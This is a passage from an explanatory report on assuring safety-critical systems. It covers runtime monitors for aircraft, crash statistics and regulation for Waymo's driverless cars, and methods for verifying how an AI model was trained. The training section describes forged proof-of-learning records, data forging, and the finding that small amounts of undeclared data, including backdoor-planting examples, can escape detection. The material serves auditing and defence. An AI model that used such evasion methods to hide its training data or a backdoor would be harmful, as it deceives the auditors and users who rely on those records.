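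Rushby would derive the monitor's limits from this system-level argument rather than from the software's detailed requirements, because developers have already tested critical code heavily against those requirements, so it will usually meet them even when the aircraft is in trouble. He also suggests using the software's tests to learn what normal behaviour looks like, and logging departures from it. Engineers could then use the log to find situations they had tested poorly.

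The two papers' titles are more radical than the main proposal. Rushby says explicitly that runtime methods should not replace assurance before deployment. He wants them mainly to handle circumstances that designers did not anticipate, such as major damage to the aircraft, and to guard against mistaken assumptions.

### Three ways a monitor can fail

Rushby illustrates the proposal with three serious airliner incidents. Each shows a requirement that a monitor for a neural network would also have to meet, although none of the incidents involved machine learning.

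The first condition is a correct specification. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to send commands to the pumps. Both had faults, and the one in charge could not send anything. The backup did not start because the system counted only one computer as failed. The requirements were wrong, so a monitor that enforced them would not have raised the alarm. A monitor with a limit based on the aircraft's needs, such as a minimum amount of fuel in each tank that feeds an engine, would have.

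The monitor also needs adequate sensors. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly because its autopilot was following almost random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, while its software assumed that no more than one could be faulty. Rushby concedes that a monitor could not have checked this assumption directly, because nothing on board could reliably tell which accelerometers were faulty. He suggests looking for unusual behaviour and switching to another source of data. The monitor for the camera system would have the same weakness if it used the camera's own images to check the position, because fog could then cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

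Finally, a monitor's fallback has to be safer than the problem it responds to. In May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset when their displays went blank. The display system had correctly measured a roll rate above 40 degrees per second, but its monitor was designed to reject such a reading as an error and reset the system.

Before the flight, engineers must choose the limits, show that the sensors can detect a violation, and test the fallback in the situations that would trigger it. The need for this work is the main limit on Rushby's proposal. A monitor may greatly reduce what the developer has to prove about the network, but it increases what they have to prove about the aircraft and its surroundings.

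### The case for evidence before use

The best argument for relying on development records is that developers can find and correct rare failures before anyone is exposed to them. Low sun on a wet runway might blind the camera system once in several years of flying. A developer can deliberately photograph or simulate those conditions and correct the network. A runtime log would record the failure only after it had happened with people on board.

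The targets in aviation make this argument especially strong. Regulators expect the developers of airliners to keep catastrophic failures so unlikely that none should occur in the whole life of an aircraft type. Rushby shows how this leads to the usual target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If ten systems each have ten ways to cause a catastrophe, there are 100 possible causes, and the allowance for each is about

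1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

According to Rushby, the lowest software failure rate that anyone can measure directly is about 10⁻³. Testing cannot come close to the target, so authorities rely on the quality of the software's development.

But the same gap makes it hard to know whether the development standards are responsible for the industry's good record. Rushby cites a study that applied static analysis, which examines code without running it, to avionics software from levels A and B. The study found significant numbers of anomalies, with no discernible difference in rate between the two levels, although level A requires more testing. One innocent explanation he offers is that some suppliers may develop both levels in the same way and add the extra tests only at the end. Certification experts also told him that MC/DC is valuable mainly because it forces engineers to write very detailed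 requirements.

He also repeats the criticism that DO-178B, the version then in force, is about correctness and not safety. A developer can show that software meets its requirements, as the A340's fuel computers may have, even when those requirements are dangerous. Experienced engineers, cautious designs and duplicate equipment may account for much of the safety record that people credit to the standard.

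This doubt is more serious for learning assurance than for DO-178C. Rushby argues that a standard of this type works best where long experience supports its methods and each new system resembles the last. Conventional flight software comes close to that description, but neural networks do not. Detailed documentation of the camera system's data would help an assessor find gaps, but there are not yet decades of flights to show how well such documentation predicts safety. Until there are, the committee's decision to stop at level C is sensible, and manufacturers have good reason to pair any network whose mistakes could be fatal with a verified monitor.

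## Driverless cars: how much operating record is enough

Aircraft makers depend on evidence gathered before an aircraft enters service, partly because nobody could fly long enough to observe a one-in-a-billion failure. Driverless cars have a much larger operating record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to answer some questions about the cars' safety with confidence, but it is still a small number for assessing rare events, new software and unfamiliar roads.

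### The rule of three

The formula for a clean audit sample also works for miles, provided that a car has the same probability *p* of failing on every mile and the outcome of one mile doesn't affect the next. After *n* miles without a failure, the 95% limit reduces to a simple rule:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three million miles without a failure is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the car fails at most about once per million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take more evidence.

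Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to road deaths. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car was no worse, a company would need

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale.

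The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is much harder to demonstrate from an operating record. It would require 3 billion hours without a failure, and a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 10,000 years to accumulate them.

Long before anyone sold rides in driverless cars, Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing would take impossibly long to confirm the very low failure rates such software requires. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side, but the reliability calculation then depends on the programs failing independently, which testing cannot confirm at such low rates either.

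In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only about a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. Being much more confident requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developers built the system, and they doubted that such evidence could support reliability claims as extreme as those in aviation.

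### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo's record includes crashes, but a company can still compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
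| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |

Waymo took its own crash data from reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and counted every crash that injured anyone, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it used police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. It gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because the human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in the San Francisco comparison and 1.95 in Phoenix.

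Using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, Waymo adjusted the injury-crash rate for human drivers up to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. The correction is uncertain and may differ between cities, but without it Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

Waymo could not adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, and people crash more often late at night. Its cars also drive some miles empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. But airbags can go off in empty cars too, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%.

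The reductions also vary by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. Rear-end crashes accounted for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, nearly half the total.

An auditor would want to know whether Waymo's list of crashes is complete, because Waymo writes the reports itself. Injury crashes are easier to check than most entries in a company's log because the injured person, the police and an insurer may each have a separate record, and NHTSA can investigate discrepancies. In a study of 25 million miles, Swiss Re, a reinsurance company working with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The study used insurance claims instead of Waymo's crash reports, so it is a useful second source despite the collaboration.

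The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, ran its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers read the crash reports and found 64 crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to tell the police. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate across four cities, but above it in Austin. The study covered driving only through 2024, before Waymo opened its Austin service to the public, so the Austin result probably comes from few miles.

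Taken together, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than the average driver there.

### Deaths

The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries.

At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human average. With one death, the bound would be about 1.75. To show an 80% reduction, Waymo would need nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death. These figures are only a rough guide, because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads.

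The fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence that deaths would fall too, because many of the errors that cause serious injuries also cause deaths. The cars had three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain that gap. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the reconstructions contain only mistakes that people made, so they would not reveal a mistake that only a computer makes. Such a mistake could be deadly but too rare to add noticeably to the injury count.

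### When the software or the road changes

The rule of three assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but Waymo's total covers several years and many software releases. Waymo defends pooling them as standard practice in road-safety research. The pooled total shows what the service as a whole has done, but someone deciding whether to approve the next release needs to know about that release.

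Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was adding roughly 17 million a month. At its average rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes a month. If a new release doubled that rate, the company would see about 23 and would probably notice. An increase in deaths would be harder to detect, because a release five times as deadly as the average human driver would still have about a 40% chance of causing no deaths in its first month.

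Waymo therefore tests each candidate release against acceptance criteria before deploying it, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works. This is a reasonable way to apply evidence from past releases to a new one. If dozens of releases have passed the same tests and then had few crashes, the next one to pass will probably have few too, provided its changes are similar to theirs and it drives on similar roads.

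A driverless car's operating record is weaker evidence of its safety in a new city, and weaker still in new weather. The cities in Waymo's comparison get no appreciable snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in a blizzard. The comparison also leaves out freeways because Waymo had too few miles on them.

Freeways then became Waymo's most serious regulatory problem. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo paused freeway rides in every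 city that had them but kept driving on surface streets.

The order is consistent with the 82% figure, because a car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, and the comparison excluded the roads these cars were on. The incidents also show why a regulator shouldn't treat every mile as an independent trial. All the cars run similar software, so a layout of cones that misleads one is likely to mislead the others.

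Events earlier in the year may be more troubling. After similar incidents on 18 May, the DMV imposed a restriction and Waymo took corrective steps, but the cars later entered a closure again. This is direct evidence against the process for finding and fixing faults, at least on freeways, and the argument for carrying evidence across releases depends on that process.

### The UN rules

The first worldwide rules for fully automated driving rely mostly on the maker's processes and reasoning. The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved them on 24 June 2026 in two versions, one under each of two treaties. One is a regulation for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which also covers countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

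Neither version of the UN rules has changed the law everywhere. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that entry into force was expected in about a month. But under a United Nations treaty notice (2026), the first version, draft Regulation 185, will count as adopted and enter into force six months after 30 July 2026, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The second version, a global technical regulation, has no direct effect on manufacturers, because each country must decide whether to put all or part of such a text into national law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

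Both versions require a safety management system, which is the maker's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until the last car leaves the road. Auditors examine it much as they would a management system for AI. The maker must also submit a safety case, the structured argument that Rushby describes for aircraft, and support it with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads. The simulators must meet credibility criteria too, because tests in a poor simulator give little evidence of how a real car will behave.

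The safety case for a car that uses freeways might include the claim that the car will not enter a closed lane. The maker could support this with simulated closures, track tests using real cones, and recordings of closures the fleet has encountered. It would also have to state its assumptions, such as that workers have put out cones or signs. An assessor can challenge any of these points. If the maker tested only in daylight, the claim is unsupported at night, however many miles the fleet has driven.

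Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal, listed on the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS* (2026), they may choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in its safety case. An assessor can therefore directly test a weak claim, such as the one about closures at night.

According to session notes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these elements and on reporting after approval than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This suits driverless cars, which meet too many situations for any fixed list of tests to cover. But two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether it is good enough.

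The UN standard requires an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, which is also hard to measure from a crash record. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. In simulations, it also uses a stricter model of a driver who is sober and watching the danger, but it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A company whose cars are much safer than the average driver could still have to prove from tests that they meet the UN standard.

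After approval, the maker must monitor its cars and report safety-related incidents and failures. Each car must carry a data recorder, which TRL, a British transport research company, compares to an aircraft's black box in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. Under the *DSSAD guidance document* for the UN rules, the recorder stores when the system switched on or off, left the conditions it was designed for, or began a fallback manoeuvre. When an event such as a collision triggers it, the recorder also stores the car's movements and sensor information. An investigator could reconstruct a crash from this record, but might find nothing useful about a car that drove past some cones, because the system may not have recognised that anything was wrong.

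### California's permits and reports

On 28 April 2026, California's DMV approved new rules covering both testing and commercial service of driverless vehicles. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that each phase of testing requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also provide a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

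By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash can only rule out rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The requirement will catch a car that makes frequent, obvious mistakes, but 50,000 miles is far too few to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The DMV has to get that assurance from the safety case.

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, including minor ones that a human driver would probably never report. Since 1 July 2026, police in California can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a moving violation. Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*, a summary by a news aggregator, says the company must pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases.

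The police notices add useful evidence because an officer, rather than the company, makes the first record. They also cover dangerous driving that causes no crash. But their number will depend on where officers are, so a low count is weak evidence of good driving.

### Which evidence has to come first

No company could meet a requirement for statistical proof about deaths before approval, because only a large fleet already in service can drive enough miles to provide it. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The model supports early release only if the cars are safer, and nobody can tell that from their mileage at that stage. Staged permits are a sensible compromise because a small fleet exposes fewer people while the record grows.

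| Evidence | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Auditors check how the maker finds and controls risks | Auditors return, and incidents show whether the system works |
| Safety case | The maker argues that the car is safe enough for particular roads and conditions | The maker revises it when an incident undermines a claim |
| Simulation, track and road tests | Results for known dangers, including rare ones | Results for each new release |
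| Data recorder | Proof that it stores the required events | Recordings of real incidents |
| Crash and violation reports | Only from test drives, earlier releases or other places | Rates for the cars now in service |

As in aviation, evidence about rare and deadly situations has to be gathered mainly before approval. Injury crashes are common enough that a large fleet's rate can be measured within months. Incidents without injuries give the quickest warning if someone records them, and the DMV was right to act on a handful of incursions without waiting for a car to hit a road worker.

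The freeway restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Because Waymo cannot build up driverless miles on California's freeways in the meantime, it will have to make its case with simulations, track tests and replays of the Burlingame closure. The DMV will have to judge whether this evidence covers future closures as well as the one in Burlingame.

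## Proving how a model was trained

Auditors of AI systems, like regulators of aircraft and driverless cars, rely heavily on what makers report about their own development work. These reports include the description of training data that the EU's AI Act requires.

Suppose the bank buys its scoring model from a vendor, which states that it trained version 3.2 on 400,000 past loans and nothing else. The statement could be false because the vendor lost track of a file that an engineer had added, or because the vendor is lying about using personal data it had no right to use. The bank can't check the statement by opening the model file, because the trained weights in it don't list the training data. Since 2021, researchers have been working on ways for an outsider to check such statements.

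### What developers disclose about training

Most large AI developers publish little about training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release.

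Scores varied widely around the average, and Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies, at around 75, 35 and 15 points. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM) reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as much as the other nine on the indicators for data, computing and other resources that go into a model. Business customers may ask for more information. If so, other developers could probably disclose more too.

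Part of the fall from 58 to 40 may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. That edition also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The added companies don't affect Meta's own score, which dropped from 60 to 31, but the new indicators might explain some of that drop.

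The index also measures disclosure rather than accuracy, so a detailed report could still contain false statements about training. Seven of the companies submitted their own transparency reports and the index team prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

Developers can also be wrong about data they describe in good faith. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LAION-5B, an open collection of images in which Stanford investigators found many pictures of child sexual abuse. Developers can also unknowingly copy a wrong licence label into a technical file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used data sets.

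### How proof-of-learning works

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a kind of record that a developer could use to show that it carried out the training that produced a model. They intended it for settling disputes over who owns a model and for checking work that a developer had sent to other people's computers. An auditor could also use such a record to test a developer's account of training.

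The method relies on the fact that training is a long series of small calculations. In each step, the program takes a batch of examples, works out how the model's error depends on each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and the learning rate sets how far the program moves the other way. Anyone who has the old weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the step. The procedure is as follows:

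1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every *k* steps. It also records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples.
2. The developer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The hashes stop the developer from later inventing data that fit the checkpoints better.
3. The verifier checks the starting point. The first weights must pass a statistical test for randomness, or come with a proof of their own if training began from an existing model. Otherwise, a thief could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim to have started with lucky numbers.
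4. The verifier picks a checkpoint W<sub>t</sub>, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded batches and settings, and obtains new weights W′<sub>t+k</sub>.
5. The verifier compares these with the weights that the developer recorded, and accepts the steps if

d(W′<sub>t+k</sub>, W<sub>t+k</sub>) ≤ δ

Here *d* is a measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers. Adding *a* and *b* before *c* can therefore give a slightly different result from adding *b* and *c* first. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) explains that software for graphics processors picks whichever method runs fastest at that moment, so the order of addition can change from one run to the next.

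These tiny differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues measured them on ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained for 200 passes through the data, or 78,000 steps. When they repeated single steps from the saved weights, the largest error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole training from the same starting weights and with the same batches, the error was about 96% of that distance, so the rerun had in effect produced a different model.

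The verifier therefore has to work in short stretches and choose a tolerance between two limits:

largest honest error over *k* steps < δ < distance between independently trained models

Software settings that fix the order of calculation cut the error over the whole training of ResNet-20 to about 57%, but lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not reduce the error for the larger ResNet-50.

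Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so Jia and colleagues suggested checking only the largest changes to the model in each pass, where they expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 12 steps and the verifier checks five of the stretches between checkpoints per pass, the verifier repeats 60 of the 390 steps, or about 15%.

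That saves computing but may not keep the data private. Over 200 passes, the chance that a given example turns up in at least one repeated batch is

1 − (1 − 60/390)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1

The developer would have to show the verifier nearly all of the training data. For a model trained in a single pass over the data, the same rate of checking would reveal only about 15% of it.

### Forged proofs

Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging a training record would take at least as much work as training the model. A year later, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that forging one takes far less. All seven researchers who wrote the original paper also worked on the second.

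A forger who has only the finished weights can produce a passing record without training the model. One kind of forgery exploits the fixed tolerance, and it passed even when the verifier checked every recorded change. Another exploits the rule for choosing which changes to check. A forger who knows the rule can prepare genuine steps for the verifier to find and make up the rest.

The first kind of forgery takes at most one forward pass (running the model once on a batch) per recorded change. An honest training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and each recorded change covers *k* steps. With *k* = 12, the forger does at most 1/36 of the work of honest training, or less than 3%.

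A record that passes the 2021 check is therefore weak evidence of honest training. However, these forgeries contain invalid steps that a better check could catch. Fang and colleagues found no practical way to produce a fully valid record with less computation than training requires, but they could not prove that none exists. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure check of this type without a better understanding of how training works.

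One improvement is to judge the error against how far the weights moved. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a test of this form, in which Ŵ<sub>i</sub> is the verifier's result for stretch *i*:

‖Ŵ<sub>i</sub> − W<sub>i</sub>‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ<sub>i</sub> − W<sub>i−1</sub>‖ + ‖W<sub>i</sub> − W<sub>i−1</sub>‖) < ε

If the recorded weights barely move, the permitted error is tiny too, so a forger can no longer hide inside a fixed allowance.

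### Checking which data the developer used

An auditor usually cares more about what went into a model than about who trained it. This is harder to prove because a thief forges a proof to avoid the cost of training, while a developer with something to hide has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend even more on a false record. Choi and colleagues therefore set out to catch any forger with a realistic amount of computing power, even one who spends more than the training cost.

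Their first new test uses a kind of short-term memory. A language model makes smaller errors on text it has just trained on, and the advantage fades as training continues. For a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint W, they define

memorisation(*d*, W) = average error on text kept out of training − error on *d*

If the developer says it used *d* between checkpoints 9 and 10, the figure should jump at checkpoint 10. The auditor can look for this pattern in a small sample of the data without repeating any training.

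The second test concerns the random numbers used in training, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. Choi and colleagues require the developer to calculate the seed from hashes of the whole data set. The seed then fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer cannot easily find another data set that fits the same checkpoints afterwards.

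The team trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and simulated several kinds of false record. They also examined published checkpoints from Pythia models with up to a billion weights.

| False record | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from two training runs joined together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data claimed before the join |
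| Invented checkpoints that blend gradually into the final model | No memory of the data claimed for them |
| Extra data that the developer did not declare | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by repeating the steps |
| Declared data that the developer partly skipped | Too many examples with little sign of memorisation |

With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests used 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Repeating suspicious stretches of training requires additional computing. The memorisation pattern was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened near the end of training.

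The method is weakest on the third row of the table, which is the most important row for an auditor looking for illegal data. The memorisation test cannot detect undeclared data because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. In the experiments, the other checks caught additions of 5% from a different source, or 50% from the same source, within one stretch of training. Choi and colleagues say that a modest amount of data in a few stretches would escape detection. A few copyrighted books could go unnoticed, as could examples that plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger).

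The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces that data during training. Developers of the largest models now use reinforcement learning for an important part of their training, so an auditor could at best verify the earlier part this way. The verifier also needs the data, the weights, the code and suitable hardware. The team suggests running the checks on isolated computers that both sides trust, to reduce the risk of leaks.

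Suliman and colleagues examined a different deception, called data forging. The developer keeps the true checkpoints but swaps the data listed beside them for other examples that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. If this worked, a company could deny having trained on someone's medical record.

Suliman and colleagues found that an informed verifier could usually detect data forging, which earlier researchers had presented as a serious threat. They tested existing forging methods on small networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights. Replacing whole batches produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than ordinary hardware noise in two common number formats, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a less precise format.

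Replacing a single example was harder to detect. In batches of 100 with bfloat16, the error this left was sometimes about the same size as the noise. A forger would still have to replace the example every time it appeared, and some replacements left much larger errors. An auditor is therefore much better able to catch a company that swaps its whole data set than one that denies using a single person's record, which may be the subject of a privacy complaint.

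The tolerance is also hard to set. In one test, repeating steps on the same type of graphics processor gave errors of around 10⁻⁸, while a different type gave 10⁻⁷. With the order of calculation fixed, the error was zero on the same type but 10⁻⁶ across types. An auditor who chose 10⁻⁸ after testing only their own machine could reject an honest developer. Before setting a tolerance, the auditor needs to know which hardware the developer used and should ideally have access to it.

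### Letting someone else keep the record

In proof-of-learning, the developer writes the training record and the auditor checks it for signs of forgery. Vandendriessche and colleagues propose having a neutral platform run the training and write the record instead. Their prototype, AIBoMGen, produces an "AI bill of materials", a structured list of what went into a model.

The developer uploads the data, an initial model and the settings, but cannot run its own code on the platform. The platform trains the model by a fixed procedure, hashes every input and output, and signs the resulting record. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a data set or model file matches the record.

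Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That added time is negligible, but these were small jobs on one computer with an ordinary graphics card. The timing test varied the number of passes through the data. Hashing takes longer as files get larger, so the result is a poor guide to how long the record would take for a data set of many terabytes.

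The bank's scoring model might suit such a platform, because the prototype handles classification from tables of data. A developer of large language models could not use it, since it supports only a few approved types of training in TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit. The bank would also have to trust the platform's operator, security and signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

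The platform does not check whether the data are accurate or biased. It also does not yet link records, so if the developer uploads a model that someone else has partly trained, the record omits the earlier training.

Signed claims are easier to introduce because developers can keep their own tools. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign statements about the data, code, settings and hardware they used, and attach them to the hash of the finished model file. A company's software would check the signature before allowing the model to be deployed, and block any model without enough evidence.

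The signature ties the statement to one exact file, so a vendor couldn't reuse the paperwork for version 3.2 when it delivers version 3.3. But the developer can still sign a false statement. The main benefit is accountability, since the vendor couldn't later deny what it had claimed. Tan and colleagues present a design and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of its cost or of how many bad models it would stop.

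### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data involved. Such proofs would remove the main drawback of methods that require an auditor to see everything. Choi and colleagues judged cryptographic proofs of training too slow to be practical in 2023, but researchers have since made progress on proofs of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose.

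Akgül and colleagues prove how a model was fine-tuned with LoRA, a limited form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The developer first commits to a data set by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint that covers the data, its sources and its licences. The software then produces a proof for each training step that the developer followed the declared procedure, and combines these into one proof for the whole run.

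The system can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum share of examples from one source. It uses fixed-point numbers, whose sums do not depend on the order of addition, so the verifier needs no tolerance for hardware noise.

Checking the final proof takes less than 200 milliseconds, and the proof is 4 to 6 megabytes. Producing it takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step, or about 2 to 3.5 days for 10,000 steps proved one after another. The model also became 2 to 3% worse at predicting text on the usual measure.

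This overhead could be acceptable for a bank that wants proof of how a vendor adapted a language model, but it would be far too high for training a large model from scratch, which involves many more weights. The proof also covers only the fine-tuning, so the bank would still have to take the original model's history on trust. And the proof would still be valid if the developer had falsely labelled pirated text as licensed before committing to it.

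### Is the running model the documented one?

Even a perfect training record is useless to the bank if the vendor runs a different model. If the bank hosts the model itself, it can calculate the file's hash and compare it with the hash in the signed record. It could also log the hash with each decision. The hash would be better evidence than a version number such as "3.2", because an engineer can change the file and forget to update the number.

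If the vendor runs the model as an online service, the bank never sees the file, so the vendor could send the correct hash while using a cheaper model. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. Some processors have a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot alter. When software and a model load there, the processor hashes them and signs the result with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer. The bank can check the signature and compare the result with the hashes of the certified version.

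Cloud companies already sell the necessary hardware, but the main AI services had not connected it to their models by spring 2026. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed four companies' documentation as of 22 May. Google offered protected virtual machines and an attestation service, and Amazon Web Services offered isolated areas on its servers, but neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock provided attestation for the AI models it served. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such option.

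Anthropic and Google signed some of the reasoning that their models produced. When a customer sends a signed passage back, the signature lets each company confirm that the passage came from its own model. The signatures do not give the customer a certificate that links an answer to a particular set of weights.

Ansari estimates that attested AI services are two to three years away and attributes the delay to companies' product decisions, since the technology already exists. A bank with a small scoring model could already run it on a rented protected machine. Issuing a separate certificate for every answer, covering the input, the weights and the output, needs perhaps five to ten more years of research. Zero-knowledge proofs of each answer are also at the research stage because they take far too much computing for large models.

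Attestation requires the bank to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the vendor. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in protected hardware. Ansari considers none of the available methods adequate against a service run by a highly capable state. Attestation covers only what runs in the protected area, so if the bank's review rule runs on an ordinary server, a valid certificate for the model would not show that the rule was switched on.

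### What a true account of training leaves open

Two developers can follow the same description of training and end up with different weights. Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly with the same data and method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The finished models' weights were about 71 units apart, which is more than the distance of a single model's weights from zero, about 55 units. The models might still behave similarly on most images, but an auditor would have to test each model's file to find out.

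Knowing the exact training data does not remove the need for tests either. Tan and colleagues accept that checking a file's integrity cannot rule out a backdoor. Ordinary faults are even harder to detect from a record. The bank could prove beyond doubt that its vendor trained the model on those 400,000 loans and still not know how the model would score people whom earlier lenders had refused.

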